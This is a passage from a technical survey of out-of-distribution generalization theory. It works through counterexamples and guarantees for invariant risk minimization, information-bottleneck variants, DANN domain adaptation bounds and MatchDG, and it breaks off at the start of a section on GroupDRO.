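Reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the sign of the prediction. Scalar IRM depends on the colour more than ERM does, and its test loss is twice that of IRM. Raising λ in IRMv1 moves the predictor steadily from the ERM solution to the scalar IRM solution, so a stronger penalty makes it less invariant.

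A short calculation shows why. Let a be the prediction when both bits are 1, and b the prediction when X1 = 1 and X2 = −1. Scalar IRM's condition in an environment with flip rate β is

a²(0.9 − 0.8β) + b²(0.1 + 0.8β) = a(0.9 − β) + b(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so any a and b that satisfy the equation at two values of β satisfy it at every β. The four solutions are a = b = 0, the invariant predictor a = b = 0.8, and two that use the colour, (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956). Scalar IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss, which is (0.956, 0.294) when the average β in training is below about 0.29. Adding any number of environments with β in that range doesn't change which solution it picks. Kamath and colleagues credit part of their analysis to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors.

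The failure does not affect classification accuracy, because all three predictors have the same sign as X1 and so each classifies 90% of the test examples correctly. They differ only in confidence. But an OOD guarantee concerns the worst-case value of a stated loss, and scalar IRM has no such guarantee here under squared loss. A similar failure occurs with logistic loss when α = 0.05.

IRM with its full constraint can also select an invariant predictor that is not optimal in the worst case. Kamath and colleagues construct environments with two invariant predictors, one based on X1 and the other on X2. The first has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ describes the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the second predictor, although its loss can approach 0.50 in other environments, slightly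 above the first predictor's 0.47.

### Sampling noise

Exact invariance rarely holds in a finite sample. Scalar IRM works when the true training environments have α = 0.25 and β = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling error by changing the pairs (α, β) to (0.245, 0.105), (0.255, 0.195) and (0.251, 0.302). Only the zero predictor satisfies scalar IRM's conditions in all three changed environments, so scalar IRM returns a predictor that outputs zero for every input.

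Arjovsky and colleagues had argued that IRM should tolerate such errors because its objective changes smoothly with the training covariances, so approximately invariant data should give an approximately invariant solution. The argument may hold for IRMv1 at a moderate λ, since a finite penalty does not force the solution to zero, but a small λ leaves the predictor close to ERM and a large one can make it useless. Kamath and colleagues suggest that λ could grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, but they knew of no principled way to choose it.

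Lopez-Paz, another of IRM's inventors, still defends the principle behind it. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that we should judge the truth of a statement by its invariance across relevant changes of environment, not by its probability under one distribution. This argument supports looking for invariance, but it does not fix IRMv1, which can miss an invariance that is present.

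### How many environments are enough

The number of training environments needed depends on what the learner compares across them and what it can assume. In Kamath and colleagues' two-bit problem, any two distinct environments determine all the predictors that satisfy IRM's full constraint. They extend this result to any finite set of inputs and labels whose probabilities vary analytically with the environment, which means that the pattern in one region determines it everywhere. Almost any two environments then identify the invariant predictors. For scalar IRM, their proof needs a continuous range of training environments. If the probabilities vary continuously but not analytically, even infinitely many training environments may be too few, because the pattern can change outside the range they cover.

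*Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves a related result for whole causal graphs. A base environment and two others identify the graph of any acyclic SCM whose noise variables can be recovered from the observed ones. Earlier results needed either a number of environments that grew with the number of variables or restrictive assumptions such as Gaussian noise. The proof compares how the log-density of all the variables changes between environments, which provides much more information than IRM's single condition on the prediction of Y. It also assumes that the causal variables are observed, that they have no hidden common causes and that every noise distribution shifts. In images and molecules, the causal variables are not observed. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) treats hidden causal variables and shows that, in its model, a number of environments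 proportional to log d is enough for d hidden variables, even when it is unknown which variables each environment alters.

Neither paper analyses IRM, so their smaller numbers do not replace the one in IRM's theorem. The closest recent result agrees with the older threshold. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies linear Gaussian data with k invariant dimensions out of d, in which the label shifts the spurious features by a different amount in each environment. Its general condition for identifying the invariant dimensions requires at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of spurious dimensions. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a restricted way.

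The kind of variation between environments matters too. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) considers invariant sets, which are sets of observed variables that predict Y in the same way in every environment. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set, but so do the direct causes together with any variable that Y does not influence. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set only if the environments vary in two ways, and an experiment may include only one of them. Some environments must disturb the effects of Y, which rules out sets containing an effect, and some must disturb the causes, which rules out sets missing a cause.

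Patel's criterion compares the whole distribution of Y, while IRM compares only its average. IRM can therefore accept environments with different amounts of label noise, as Arjovsky and colleagues intended, but it also excludes fewer wrong answers. Even with suitable environments, spurious effects might cancel by coincidence. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has to assume that spurious predictors never exactly make up for an omitted invariant one. Patel makes a similar assumption, as do Zhou and colleagues.

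### Identifiable but hard to learn

An identifiable solution is one that perfect knowledge of the training distributions would determine. Learning it from a finite sample takes enough examples and enough computation as well. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (E·γ²),

where E is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious features differ between them. The formula applies once the environments expose every spurious direction. Doubling E halves the number of examples needed in each environment, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ cuts the total to a quarter. If γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. In their simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20% to 100%. Two environments that differ greatly can therefore be worth more than many similar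 ones, as long as they identify the solution at all.

Patel obtains a slower rate without assuming linearity. The error in comparing environments generally shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the sample size, and the smallest environment limits the rate. The usual statistical tests are also unreliable. Two natural designs, meant to reject a truly invariant set 5% of the time, rejected it 49% and 100% of the time.

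Computation can be an obstacle even when there is enough data. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that with two environments, deciding whether a non-trivial linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every dataset unless P = NP. The problem stays hard even when the answer is identifiable. Zhou and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by assuming instead that a certain problem of finding a few hidden predictive coordinates is hard for typical inputs. They build datasets from which an exhaustive search, but no fast algorithm, could learn the invariant direction with a moderate number of examples. On small synthetic problems, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as their exhaustive search.

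These results concern hard cases. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods work, for example when a few spurious features' correlations with the label change strongly between environments. But IRM's theorem assumes an exact solution of its objective, which nobody could compute in the hard cases.

### The table entry in full

Ahuja and colleagues describe the record under PIIF in three words: "IRM succeeds sometimes". A full entry would have to separate the cases:

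| Setting | Guarantee for IRM |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, FIIF or PIIF | Yes, with more than d − r + d/r training environments in linear general position |
| Linear classification, PIIF, Gaussian features | Yes, if the environments outnumber the spurious dimensions; otherwise no |
| Linear classification, FIIF, no overlap in the spurious features | No |
| Nonlinear representations | No general theorem; a near-solution can behave like ERM on distant test data |

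Each "Yes" also assumes correct environment labels, known training distributions and an exact solution of the constrained objective. None covers IRMv1 with a finite λ and a finite sample, which is what people run. "PIIF" marks the cases in which IRM has an advantage, since ERM has the same guarantee in linear regression under FIIF. It is not a condition of the regression theorem. Chen and colleagues' graph problems call for neural networks and so belong in the last row, which means that a "Yes" for IRM in a table about graphs is a stronger claim than anyone has proved.

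## IB-IRM: adding an information bottleneck

IRM has no guarantee in linear classification under FIIF when the spurious features can leave their training range. Ahuja and colleagues designed IB-IRM for this case. It keeps IRM's constraint that one classifier must be optimal in every training environment, and adds an information bottleneck, which favours representations that retain little about the input. The ten-row table lists IB-IRM as having a guarantee under both PIIF and FIIF. One part of that entry comes from a regression result and the other from a classification result, which depends on how the spurious features arise.

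### Many classifiers that count as invariant

The noiseless two-bit example of support overlap, in which the label Y equals C, also shows the problem. Let C be a fair coin, and let S agree with C with probability p, where p is above one half and differs between training environments. The rule given there belongs to a family of rules of the form

predict 1 if a·C + b·S ≥ (a + b)/2.

Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives a·(C − ½) + b·(S − ½). The first term is ±a/2 and the second is ±b/2. If a is larger than |b|, the sign of the sum depends only on C, so the rule classifies all four combinations of C and S correctly. Infinitely many rules meet this condition, and every one with b ≠ 0 uses the spurious bit.

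They all satisfy IRM's constraint too, because a rule that makes no errors is optimal in every environment. Adding environments does not rule any of them out, because a new value of p changes only how often each combination occurs, and a rule that is right on all four combinations is right at any frequencies. In IRM's regression theorem, by contrast, enough varied environments exclude every wrong predictor.

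Without overlap for S, only the rules with b = 0 are safe. Ahuja and colleagues note that the classifier with the widest margin between the classes would have b = 0 in this example. Choosing the classifier this way has no guarantee once the labels are noisy and the input mixes C and S.

### How far the test features may move

In the general model, an invertible matrix mixes vectors C and S into the input. The label is 1 if w·C ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, where w has length 1, and noise then flips the label with probability q < ½. The distributions of C and S may change between environments, while w and q stay fixed. The labelling rule achieves the lowest possible worst-case error, which is q.

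Theorem 2 of Ahuja and colleagues is the impossibility result behind the first row of their table: no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an error of q if the test values of C can be anything. The training values of C must be bounded and strictly separable, which means that they all lie at least some distance c > 0 from the boundary w·C = 0. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a classifier differs from the labelling rule at a single input. In an environment that contains only this input, its error is 1 − q. Only the labelling rule therefore achieves q everywhere.
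2. If no training value of C is longer than R, adding a vector of length up to c/(2R) to w leaves every training point on the same side of the boundary. Infinitely many boundaries could therefore have produced the same training data.
3. An algorithm returns one classifier for one dataset, so it is right for at most one of these boundaries.

The proof needs at least two invariant features, since otherwise the boundary cannot tilt. In the two-bit example, the threshold is uncertain instead. Thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7 on C both fit the training data but classify a test value of 0.5 differently. The result also holds under PIIF, so neither invariance nor a bottleneck avoids it.

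Theorem 3 therefore assumes that every test value of C also occurs in training, and that the training values of S are bounded. If the test data also satisfy joint support overlap, every ERM or IRM solution is optimal in the worst case, including solutions that use S. If S can leave its training range, both methods fail. Because of the margin, when the training values of S have length at most R, a weight vector on S of length up to c/(2R) changes no training prediction. A classifier with such a weight solves both ERM and IRM exactly, but a large enough value of S at test time reverses its prediction.

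### Choosing the predictor with the least entropy

Under the information bottleneck principle, a representation should predict the label and otherwise retain as little about the input as possible. For a deterministic representation Φ, the information retained equals the entropy of Φ(X). The two-bit example has three candidate representations. H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p.

| Representation | Entropy in bits | Entropy at p = 0.9 | Training error at p = 0.9 |
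|---|---|---|---|
| C and S | 1 + H(p) | 1.47 | 0 |
| C only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S only | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Among the representations with no training error, C alone has the lowest entropy. Comparing the entropy of the output a·C + b·S gives the same result, because the output takes two values if b = 0 and four values for the other error-free rules.

Here the bottleneck finds the right feature without any invariance constraint, but another example from Ahuja and colleagues shows that it can select the wrong one. Let C1 and C2 be fair bits. The label is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree, and noise flips it with probability 0.25. S is a copy of the noisy label, flipped with probability 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in another. Predictions from S are wrong 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the environment, compared with 25% for predictions from C1 and C2. S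 also has lower entropy, 1 bit against 2 bits for the pair, so the bottleneck alone selects S.

With a loss that depends on predicted probabilities, such as cross-entropy, IRM's constraint excludes S because, when S = 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first environment but 0.8 in the second. Under 0–1 loss, the constraint would allow S, because the best prediction from S alone is S itself in both environments.

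IB-IRM combines the two principles. Its objective is to

minimize over Φ and w: the sum over the training environments of the entropy of the output w∘Φ,

subject to: the average risk is at most a threshold r, and w is optimal on Φ in every training environment.

IB-ERM is the same problem without the invariance constraint.

### The guarantee under FIIF

The first half of Theorem 4 concerns linear classification, with these assumptions:

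- The labels follow the linear model above.
- The training values of C are bounded and strictly separable, and every test value of C occurs in training.
- In every training environment, S = A·C + W. The matrix A is fixed, and the noise W is bounded, has mean zero and is independent of C.
- The loss is 0–1 loss, and r equals the noise rate q, which the user must therefore know.

Under these assumptions, every solution of IB-IRM and every solution of IB-ERM is optimal in the worst case, even if S takes arbitrary values at test time. ERM and IRM still fail. The proof is by contradiction. If a solution puts some weight v on S, its output is a linear function of C plus the noise term v·W. Because the solution has the lowest possible error, it agrees with the labelling rule for every value of W. The noise term has mean zero, so it cannot always shift the output in the same direction, and removing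 it leaves every training prediction unchanged. A sum of two independent, non-constant variables has more entropy than either of them, so removing the noise term also lowers the entropy. This contradicts the assumption that the original was a solution.

This argument works for discrete features but has a gap for continuous ones. The entropy of a continuous variable falls when the variable is scaled down, so Ahuja and colleagues impose a minimum length on the weights. In their proof, they do not check that the predictor still meets this minimum after they remove the noise term.

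A small example shows that the gap matters. Let C be uniform on the two intervals from −2 to −1 and from 1 to 2, let W be uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and let S = C + W. Suppose the weights on C and S must have length at least 1. The predictor C meets this constraint and has an entropy of 1 bit. The predictor 0.8·C − 0.6·S, which equals 0.2·C − 0.6·W, also has weights of length 1. It classifies every training example correctly and has an entropy below −0.6 bits (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative), so the bottleneck selects a predictor that uses S. The same can happen with several invariant features.

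A sparsity penalty on the weights would not replace the bottleneck. The input mixes C and S, so a predictor that ignores S may still need nonzero weights on every input variable.

IB-ERM has this guarantee without environment labels. Its formal objective sums entropies over environments, but the theorem has no minimum number of environments, so it also covers a single one, where no labels are needed. In the ten-row table, IB-ERM would have a "Yes" for the guarantee, a "No" for environments known and "FIIF" for SCM support. The labels that IB-IRM requires don't help under FIIF, because a predictor with the lowest possible error in every environment automatically satisfies the invariance constraint.

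### The guarantee under PIIF

The second half of Theorem 4 concerns linear regression. It assumes the model of IRM's theorem, with d input dimensions and more than 2d training environments in linear general position. The label noise must be correlated with the spurious features in at least one environment. The loss is squared error, and r lies between the variance of the noise and the variance of the label. Under these assumptions, every solution of IRM or IB-IRM is optimal in the worst case, while ERM and IB-ERM fail.

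This result does not depend on the bottleneck. Only the ideal predictor and the predictor that outputs zero for every input satisfy the invariance constraint here, and the threshold r excludes the zero predictor. The entry "PIIF & FIIF" therefore combines a regression result that relies only on invariance with a classification result that relies only on the bottleneck.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove a result that needs both invariance and the bottleneck. In the simplest case, the label is a noisy copy of a bit C. One spurious bit is a copy of the label whose error rate differs between environments, and a second is a copy of C with a fixed error rate. Invariance excludes the first spurious bit and the bottleneck excludes the second. This result supports the row of their table where only IB-IRM succeeds, which is PIIF classification without spurious overlap.

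The result applies only to a narrow setting that the row does not describe. All features are binary, the representation can only select input features, and the distributions of C and of the label noise are the same in every environment. The result does not cover changes in the mix of classes.

### From entropy to variance

Entropy is hard to minimize directly, so the practical version of IB-IRM penalizes variance. It minimizes

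the sum over e of [R^e(Φ) + λ·(IRMv1 penalty in e) + γ·Var(Φ)],

where Φ outputs the prediction, and λ and γ set the strengths of the penalties. The step from entropy to variance uses two inequalities. The average entropy within environments is at most the entropy of the pooled data. Among continuous variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Reducing the variance therefore lowers an upper limit on the entropy.

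Variance and entropy can still rank predictors differently. In the two-bit example with p = 0.9, the output C has a variance of 0.25, while C − 0.5·S has a variance of only 0.11, even though it has higher entropy and uses the spurious bit. The training loss counteracts this because the second output is less confident about the most common examples. Ahuja and colleagues prove that with exponential loss, the two effects balance in this example and the minimum is at b = 0.

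Gradient descent without the penalty also approaches b = 0 here, but slowly. In Ahuja and colleagues' comparison with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, the ratio |b/a| under ERM is still at least 0.09 when IB-ERM has brought it down to 0.001. The penalty can therefore help even where ERM would eventually reach b = 0.

The practical version also departs from the theorem in other ways. Theorem 4 concerns the entropy of the output, but Ahuja and colleagues found that penalizing the layer before the output worked much better on coloured digits. They acknowledge that their method also has the known failures of the IRMv1 penalty. For inputs that mix C and S nonlinearly, they suggest recovering C and S first and then applying the linear theory, but the recovery methods need strong assumptions of their own.

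### When the spurious feature has less entropy

In the FIIF half of Theorem 4, S is a noisy function of C, so using S adds entropy. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reversed the relation to C = S + W. Their first counterexample has these values, shown here without label noise:

| Environment | S | W | C | Label |
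|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −1 or 1 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Test | 1 | −2 or 2 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The sign of S predicts every training label. Within each training environment, S is constant and has an entropy of 0, while C has an entropy of 1 bit. IB-IRM and IB-ERM therefore select S. At test time S is always 1, so the predictor is wrong half the time, even though every test value of C occurred in training. The example is extreme because each training environment contains only one class.

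The second counterexample has both classes in each environment. C is uniform on −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4, and its sign determines the label. S is 1 or −1 in one training environment and 0.5 or −0.5 in the other, with the positive value for label 1. At test time, the signs of S are reversed. C has an entropy of 2.58 bits and S has 1 bit, so the bottleneck again selects S, and every test prediction is wrong. A nonlinear representation could reduce C to its sign, which also has 1 bit, but C and S would then tie, and the bottleneck would still not favor C.

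From these cases Deng and Jia derive a general condition for failure, which holds when a linear boundary separates the training values of S by label and S has less entropy than C in every training environment. Comparing these entropies is sound when there is a single invariant feature, but it can mislead when there are several, because the entropy that matters is that of the prediction, not that of all the invariant features together. Suppose the label is the sign of C1 + C2, this sum takes two values, and C1 − C2 independently takes eight, all equally likely. The pair then has 4 bits of entropy. Let S be the sum plus a small noise term with two values, so that S has 2 bits. Deng and Jia's condition holds, but the predictor C1 + C2 has only 1 bit, so the bottleneck selects it.

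The requirement that a boundary separate the values of S is easy to meet in high dimensions. If S depends only on the label and the environment, as in the second counterexample, each training environment contributes two points. Deng and Jia note that a linear boundary can probably separate o random points in o dimensions, whatever their labels. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, S would therefore probably be separable if there were fewer than 500 training environments.

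*Diagnosing and Rectifying Fake OOD Invariance*, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the ten-row table), examines a similar weakness. The paper calls a function of the spurious features "fake invariant" if it appears invariant in training when combined with C, as S does in the two-bit example. Its theory concerns InvRat and IIB, two related methods that search for a representation that makes the label independent of the environment. IIB also adds a bottleneck.

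The paper concludes that IIB cannot eliminate fake invariant features, but its proof shows only that some representation with fake features scores at least as well as one containing all the invariant and fake features. To show that IIB would select fake features, the proof would have to compare the first representation with the invariant features alone. The paper's experiments are more informative about IB-IRM. On digits combined with misleading colours and background images, adding a bottleneck to IRM raised accuracy from 50.1% to 59.7% when the relations of colour and background to the label both changed at test time, compared with 96.1% without a shift.

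### Replacing one assumption with another

Deng and Jia propose a remedy that asks a person for extra labels. Their algorithm, counterfactual supervision-based information bottleneck (CSIB), repeats these steps:

1. Train with IB-ERM, and separate the directions of the input that the learned representation uses from those that it ignores.
2. Take one training example and make two altered copies of it. In one copy, set the used directions to a large negative value, and in the other to a large positive value. Leave the ignored directions unchanged.
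3. Ask for the correct label of each copy. If the labels are the same, the used directions were spurious. Remove them from the data and start again. If the labels differ, keep the classifier.

Deng and Jia prove that CSIB finds an optimal predictor in all three cases: when S is a noisy function of C, when C is a noisy function of S (provided that a linear boundary separates the training values of S by label), and when the label produces S. CSIB needs only one training environment. They also weaken the overlap assumption by letting C take new values at test time, as long as every linear classifier on C that is optimal in training remains optimal.

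CSIB requires someone to construct and label the altered examples. This is possible in a linear model, but an image with some of its learned features set to extreme values may not show anything a person can label. CSIB also inherits the variance approximation, which Deng and Jia say causes some of its remaining errors in simulations.

*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) proposes CE-IRM, which instead penalizes the entropy that remains in the representation once the label is known. Under the paper's theorem, CE-IRM recovers the invariant features if the learned features are a linear mixture of C and S, C and S are independent given the label, and C has less entropy than S given the label.

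The independence condition usually fails when S = A·C + W, the case that Theorem 4 covers, because S then varies with C within each class. The entropy condition fails in Deng and Jia's second counterexample, where, given the label, C still takes three values but S is constant within each environment, so CE-IRM would select S as well. In effect, the theorem assumes that the spurious feature S varies more than C within each class. CIGA's theorem for graphs assumes nearly the same inequality, H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y).

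## What is proved about DANN, MatchDG and GroupDRO

The theorems behind IRM and IB-IRM concern worst-case risk over all the environments that an SCM allows. The ten-row table has "N/A" in that column for DANN, MatchDG and GroupDRO, but these methods have theorems for other settings. DANN's cover a single target domain, MatchDG's cover training data with known matches between examples, and GroupDRO's cover mixtures of the training groups. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues object that DANN, MatchDG and similar methods need target data or the true predictor, which is a stronger assumption than the paper's own setting requires.

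### DANN and the domain adaptation bound

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) for domain adaptation. In this setting, the learner has labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain, where people will use the model. For example, the source might be film reviews marked as positive or negative, and the target unmarked book reviews. DANN has three parts:

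- The feature extractor turns an input into features.
- The label predictor predicts the class from the features. Its loss, L_y, covers only source examples, because only they have labels.
- The domain classifier predicts from the same features whether an example came from the source or the target. Its loss, L_d, covers both domains.

The goal of training is a saddle point of L_y − λ·L_d, where the feature extractor and the label predictor minimize the expression and the domain classifier maximizes it by reducing its own loss. The features should then predict the class but not the domain. To train all three parts with ordinary gradient descent, Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer in front of the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, so the feature extractor moves in the direction that makes the domain classifier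 worse.

The motivation is a bound on the target error. In the version by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, every classifier h in a class H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + J.

Here ε_S and ε_T are the error rates in the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference between the domains in how often two classifiers from H disagree. J is the best joint error, which is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H achieves. With finite samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow. The proof takes three steps, in which h* is the classifier with the best joint error:

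1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target.
2. That rate is at most ½·d(S, T) higher than their rate of disagreement in the source.
3. Their rate of disagreement in the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

DANN's training reduces the source error and an estimate of the divergence. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate the divergence, because a low divergence means that a classifier cannot distinguish the domains well. Calculating J, however, requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues explain that they make no strong assumption about how the data arise, so they can bound the error only relative to the best joint classifier. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that no amount of alignment can make the target error small if the best joint classifier is bad.

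The bound therefore differs from an OOD guarantee. It applies to one target domain, whose inputs the learner has already seen, and it limits the error there without showing that the error is the lowest possible. It also involves no SCM that could determine J.

### When aligned features help and when they mislead

Much depends on the target, as a small example shows. Suppose half the source photographs show cows on grass and half show camels on sand. Suppose also that DANN achieves its ideal outcome, in which the features have the same distribution in both domains and the source error is zero.

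| Target photographs | Solutions with aligned features and no source errors |
|---|---|
| 50% cows on grass, 50% camels on grass | All are right on every target photograph |
| 50% cows on sand, 50% camels on grass | Some are right on every target photograph, others wrong on every one |
| 90% cows on grass, 10% camels on grass | None exist |

In the first row, DANN has an advantage over ERM. With aligned features, DANN predicts "cow" for half the photographs in each domain. The source contains cows on grass, so the classifier labels them "cow", and they account for that half. It must therefore label the camels on grass correctly. ERM lacks this constraint and could label every grassy photograph a cow.

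In the second row, features that record only the animal and features that record only the background are both aligned, and both give zero source error. However, a classifier trained on the background features misclassifies every target photograph. A classifier that used the animal would have a joint error of 0, but the best joint error is 1 when the features contain only the background. Alignment can therefore raise the joint error, the one term of the bound that DANN cannot measure. The data follow FIIF in both rows, so an entry for DANN under "SCM support" would not distinguish the case where DANN succeeds from the case where it fails.

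*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao et al., 2019) gives a continuous example of the same failure. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with positive labels above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with positive labels below 1½. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is correct in both domains. Adding 1 to the source inputs and subtracting 1 from the target inputs aligns the domains perfectly, but places the positive half of each on the negative half of the other. For any classifier that uses the aligned inputs, the source and target errors add up to 1.

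The third row illustrates a more general problem, which arises whenever the environment changes the mix of classes. Zhao and colleagues prove that

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½·(D_Y − D_Z)²,

provided that D_Y is at least D_Z. D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the label distributions of the two domains, and D_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Better alignment lowers D_Z and so raises the minimum joint error.

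With 50% cows in the source and 90% in the target, D_Y is 0.38, so the bound gives a joint error of at least 0.07 if the features are perfectly aligned. Comparing prediction rates directly gives a much stronger limit. The classifier predicts "cow" at the same rate r in both domains, so its source error is at least |r − 0.5| and its target error at least |0.9 − r|. The sum is at least 0.4, so a classifier without source errors would be wrong on at least 40% of the target photographs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. In their own continuous example, where the label proportions are equal, it gives a minimum of 0 although the true joint error is 1.

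A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), stresses that the bound holds for any algorithm. It calls combining invariant features with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. Zhao and colleagues also ran DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose during the first few iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in appearance, so the label proportions may not be the only cause of the decline.

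### Using DANN without target data

In OOD generalization, the learner has no target data. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (Li, Shen and colleagues) points out that researchers still use DANN as a baseline in this setting. The domain classifier must then distinguish the training environments from each other. But the divergence in the bound is between the source and the target, and making the training environments look alike does not limit their distance from an unseen one.

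No other algorithm could fill this gap without restricting the unseen environments. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a recent alternative called testable learning with distribution shift. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must either return a predictor with low risk or reject the target sample.

Rejection would be sensible in the second row of the photograph example, where no target photograph has a combination of animal and background that occurred in the source. But a learner can use unlabelled inputs only to detect that the photographs are unfamiliar, not that the labelling rule has changed, so a guarantee of low risk still needs an assumption about the labels.

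### MatchDG and its causal graph

DANN aligns whole domains even if they contain different things. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, propose aligning individual examples instead. They use the word "object" for whatever a set of inputs has in common, such as the person in several photographs taken from different angles. Their SCM has these relations:

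- The object O may be correlated with the domain D.
- The causal features depend only on the object: X_C ← g_C(O).
- The other features depend on the domain as well: X_A ← g_A(D, O, noise).
- Both sets of features generate the input: X ← g_X(X_C, X_A, noise).
- The causal features determine the label, apart from noise: Y ← h(X_C, noise).

The label noise is independent of everything else, so the data meet the independence condition for FIIF, which explains MatchDG's entry in the ten-row table. However, objects can differ between domains, so the distribution of X_C can change. Chen and colleagues' definition of C rules out such a change.

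If the distribution of X_C changes, DANN's condition excludes the right features. Mahajan and colleagues prove that X_C is generally not independent of the domain, even within a single class. In their example, the sign of a causal feature x_C determines the label, and the two observed inputs are x1 = x_C + α and x2 = α, where α is 1 in one training domain and 2 in the other. The values of x_C differ between the domains so that, within each class, x1 has the same distribution in both domains.

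A threshold on x1 classifies every training example correctly and satisfies class-conditional invariance, a stricter condition than DANN's. Its accuracy falls to 62.5% in a test domain with α = 0. A classifier based on x1 − x2, which equals x_C, is correct in every domain but violates the invariance condition.

### What perfect matches prove

When we know which examples from different domains share an object, Mahajan and colleagues minimize the classification loss under the constraint that these matched examples have the same representation Φ. In practice, they penalize the distance between the matched representations instead of enforcing the constraint.

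MatchDG's main theorem assumes unlimited data from a finite number of domains. Under this assumption, X_C is among the representations that satisfy the constraint, which is necessity but not sufficiency in the terms of Gui and colleagues' table. In addition, for some penalty strength, a classifier that minimizes the penalized loss is the true function, provided that the object and the domain together do not completely determine any feature that the domain influences.

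The theorem does not specify the penalty strength or state that every minimizer is correct, so it is not an OOD guarantee. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that X_C is not identifiable, even when the objects are known, because several versions of X_C can produce the same data. They therefore aim for a stable representation instead of a unique one.

In linear models, however, perfect matches can rule out all dependence on spurious features. In the noiseless two-bit example, only the rules a·C + b·S with b = 0 are safe. If two matched examples have C = 0 but different values of S, their representations can be equal only if b = 0, so this one pair excludes every unsafe rule, whereas IRM's constraint excludes none. With more spurious dimensions, the differences between matched examples must span all of them.

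The same reasoning applies to the PIIF coin example. If Φ must be the same for both values of S, it can depend only on C, and the classifier is right 75% of the time at every flip rate. So perfect matching can also work under PIIF, despite the table's FIIF entry. For nonlinear representations, matching is limited to the support of the matched pairs. A network could produce the same representation for S = 0 and S = 1, the only values in those pairs, but a different one for S = 5.

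Perfect matching fails if the environment affects the label directly, as in Y ← f(C, E, N). For example, if two hospitals use different thresholds to diagnose the same disease, scans of one patient from each hospital would be a perfect match but could have different correct labels.

### What changes when the matches are learned

Usually nobody knows the matches, and MatchDG has to estimate them:

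1. It pairs examples of the same class from different domains at random.
2. It trains a representation that brings paired examples together and separates examples of different classes.
3. At regular intervals, it replaces the pairs with the closest same-class examples in the current representation.
4. Once this has converged, it trains a classifier with a penalty on the distance between the final pairs.

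The theorem about perfect matches does not show that the procedure finds the right pairs. The procedure assumes that two examples of the same class are at least as similar in their causal features as two of different classes. Label noise breaks this assumption because examples with the same C can then have different labels. If C has a single value in each class, any same-class pair is a true match, so even the random pairs in step 1 are correct.

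In the PIIF coin example, let S differ from the label with probability 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. Two examples of the same class from different environments then agree in S 74% of the time but in C only 62.5%. Step 2 would therefore favor S over C, and the learned matches would strengthen the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

Mahajan and colleagues tested MatchDG's matches on rotated images of handwritten digits, where each original image is an object and each angle is a domain. MatchDG's closest match was the true one for 29% of images, against 16% for a representation trained by ERM. In a hard case with only two training angles, accuracy on unseen angles was 59.7% for ERM, 69.7% for MatchDG and 80.4% with perfect matches. The learned matches therefore gave about half the gain of perfect matches, on a dataset where every image has a true match in every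 training domain.

Another experiment used a simple spurious feature and a more complex stable one. Matching examples with the same value of the stable feature raised accuracy in the test domain from 57.6% under ERM to 77.8%. DANN reached 53.0%. Matching random examples from the same class reached only 59.5%, so the gain depended on knowing which examples had the same stable value.

### GroupDRO and mixtures of groups

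GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, needs no shared representation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into m groups with distributions P_1 to P_m, and

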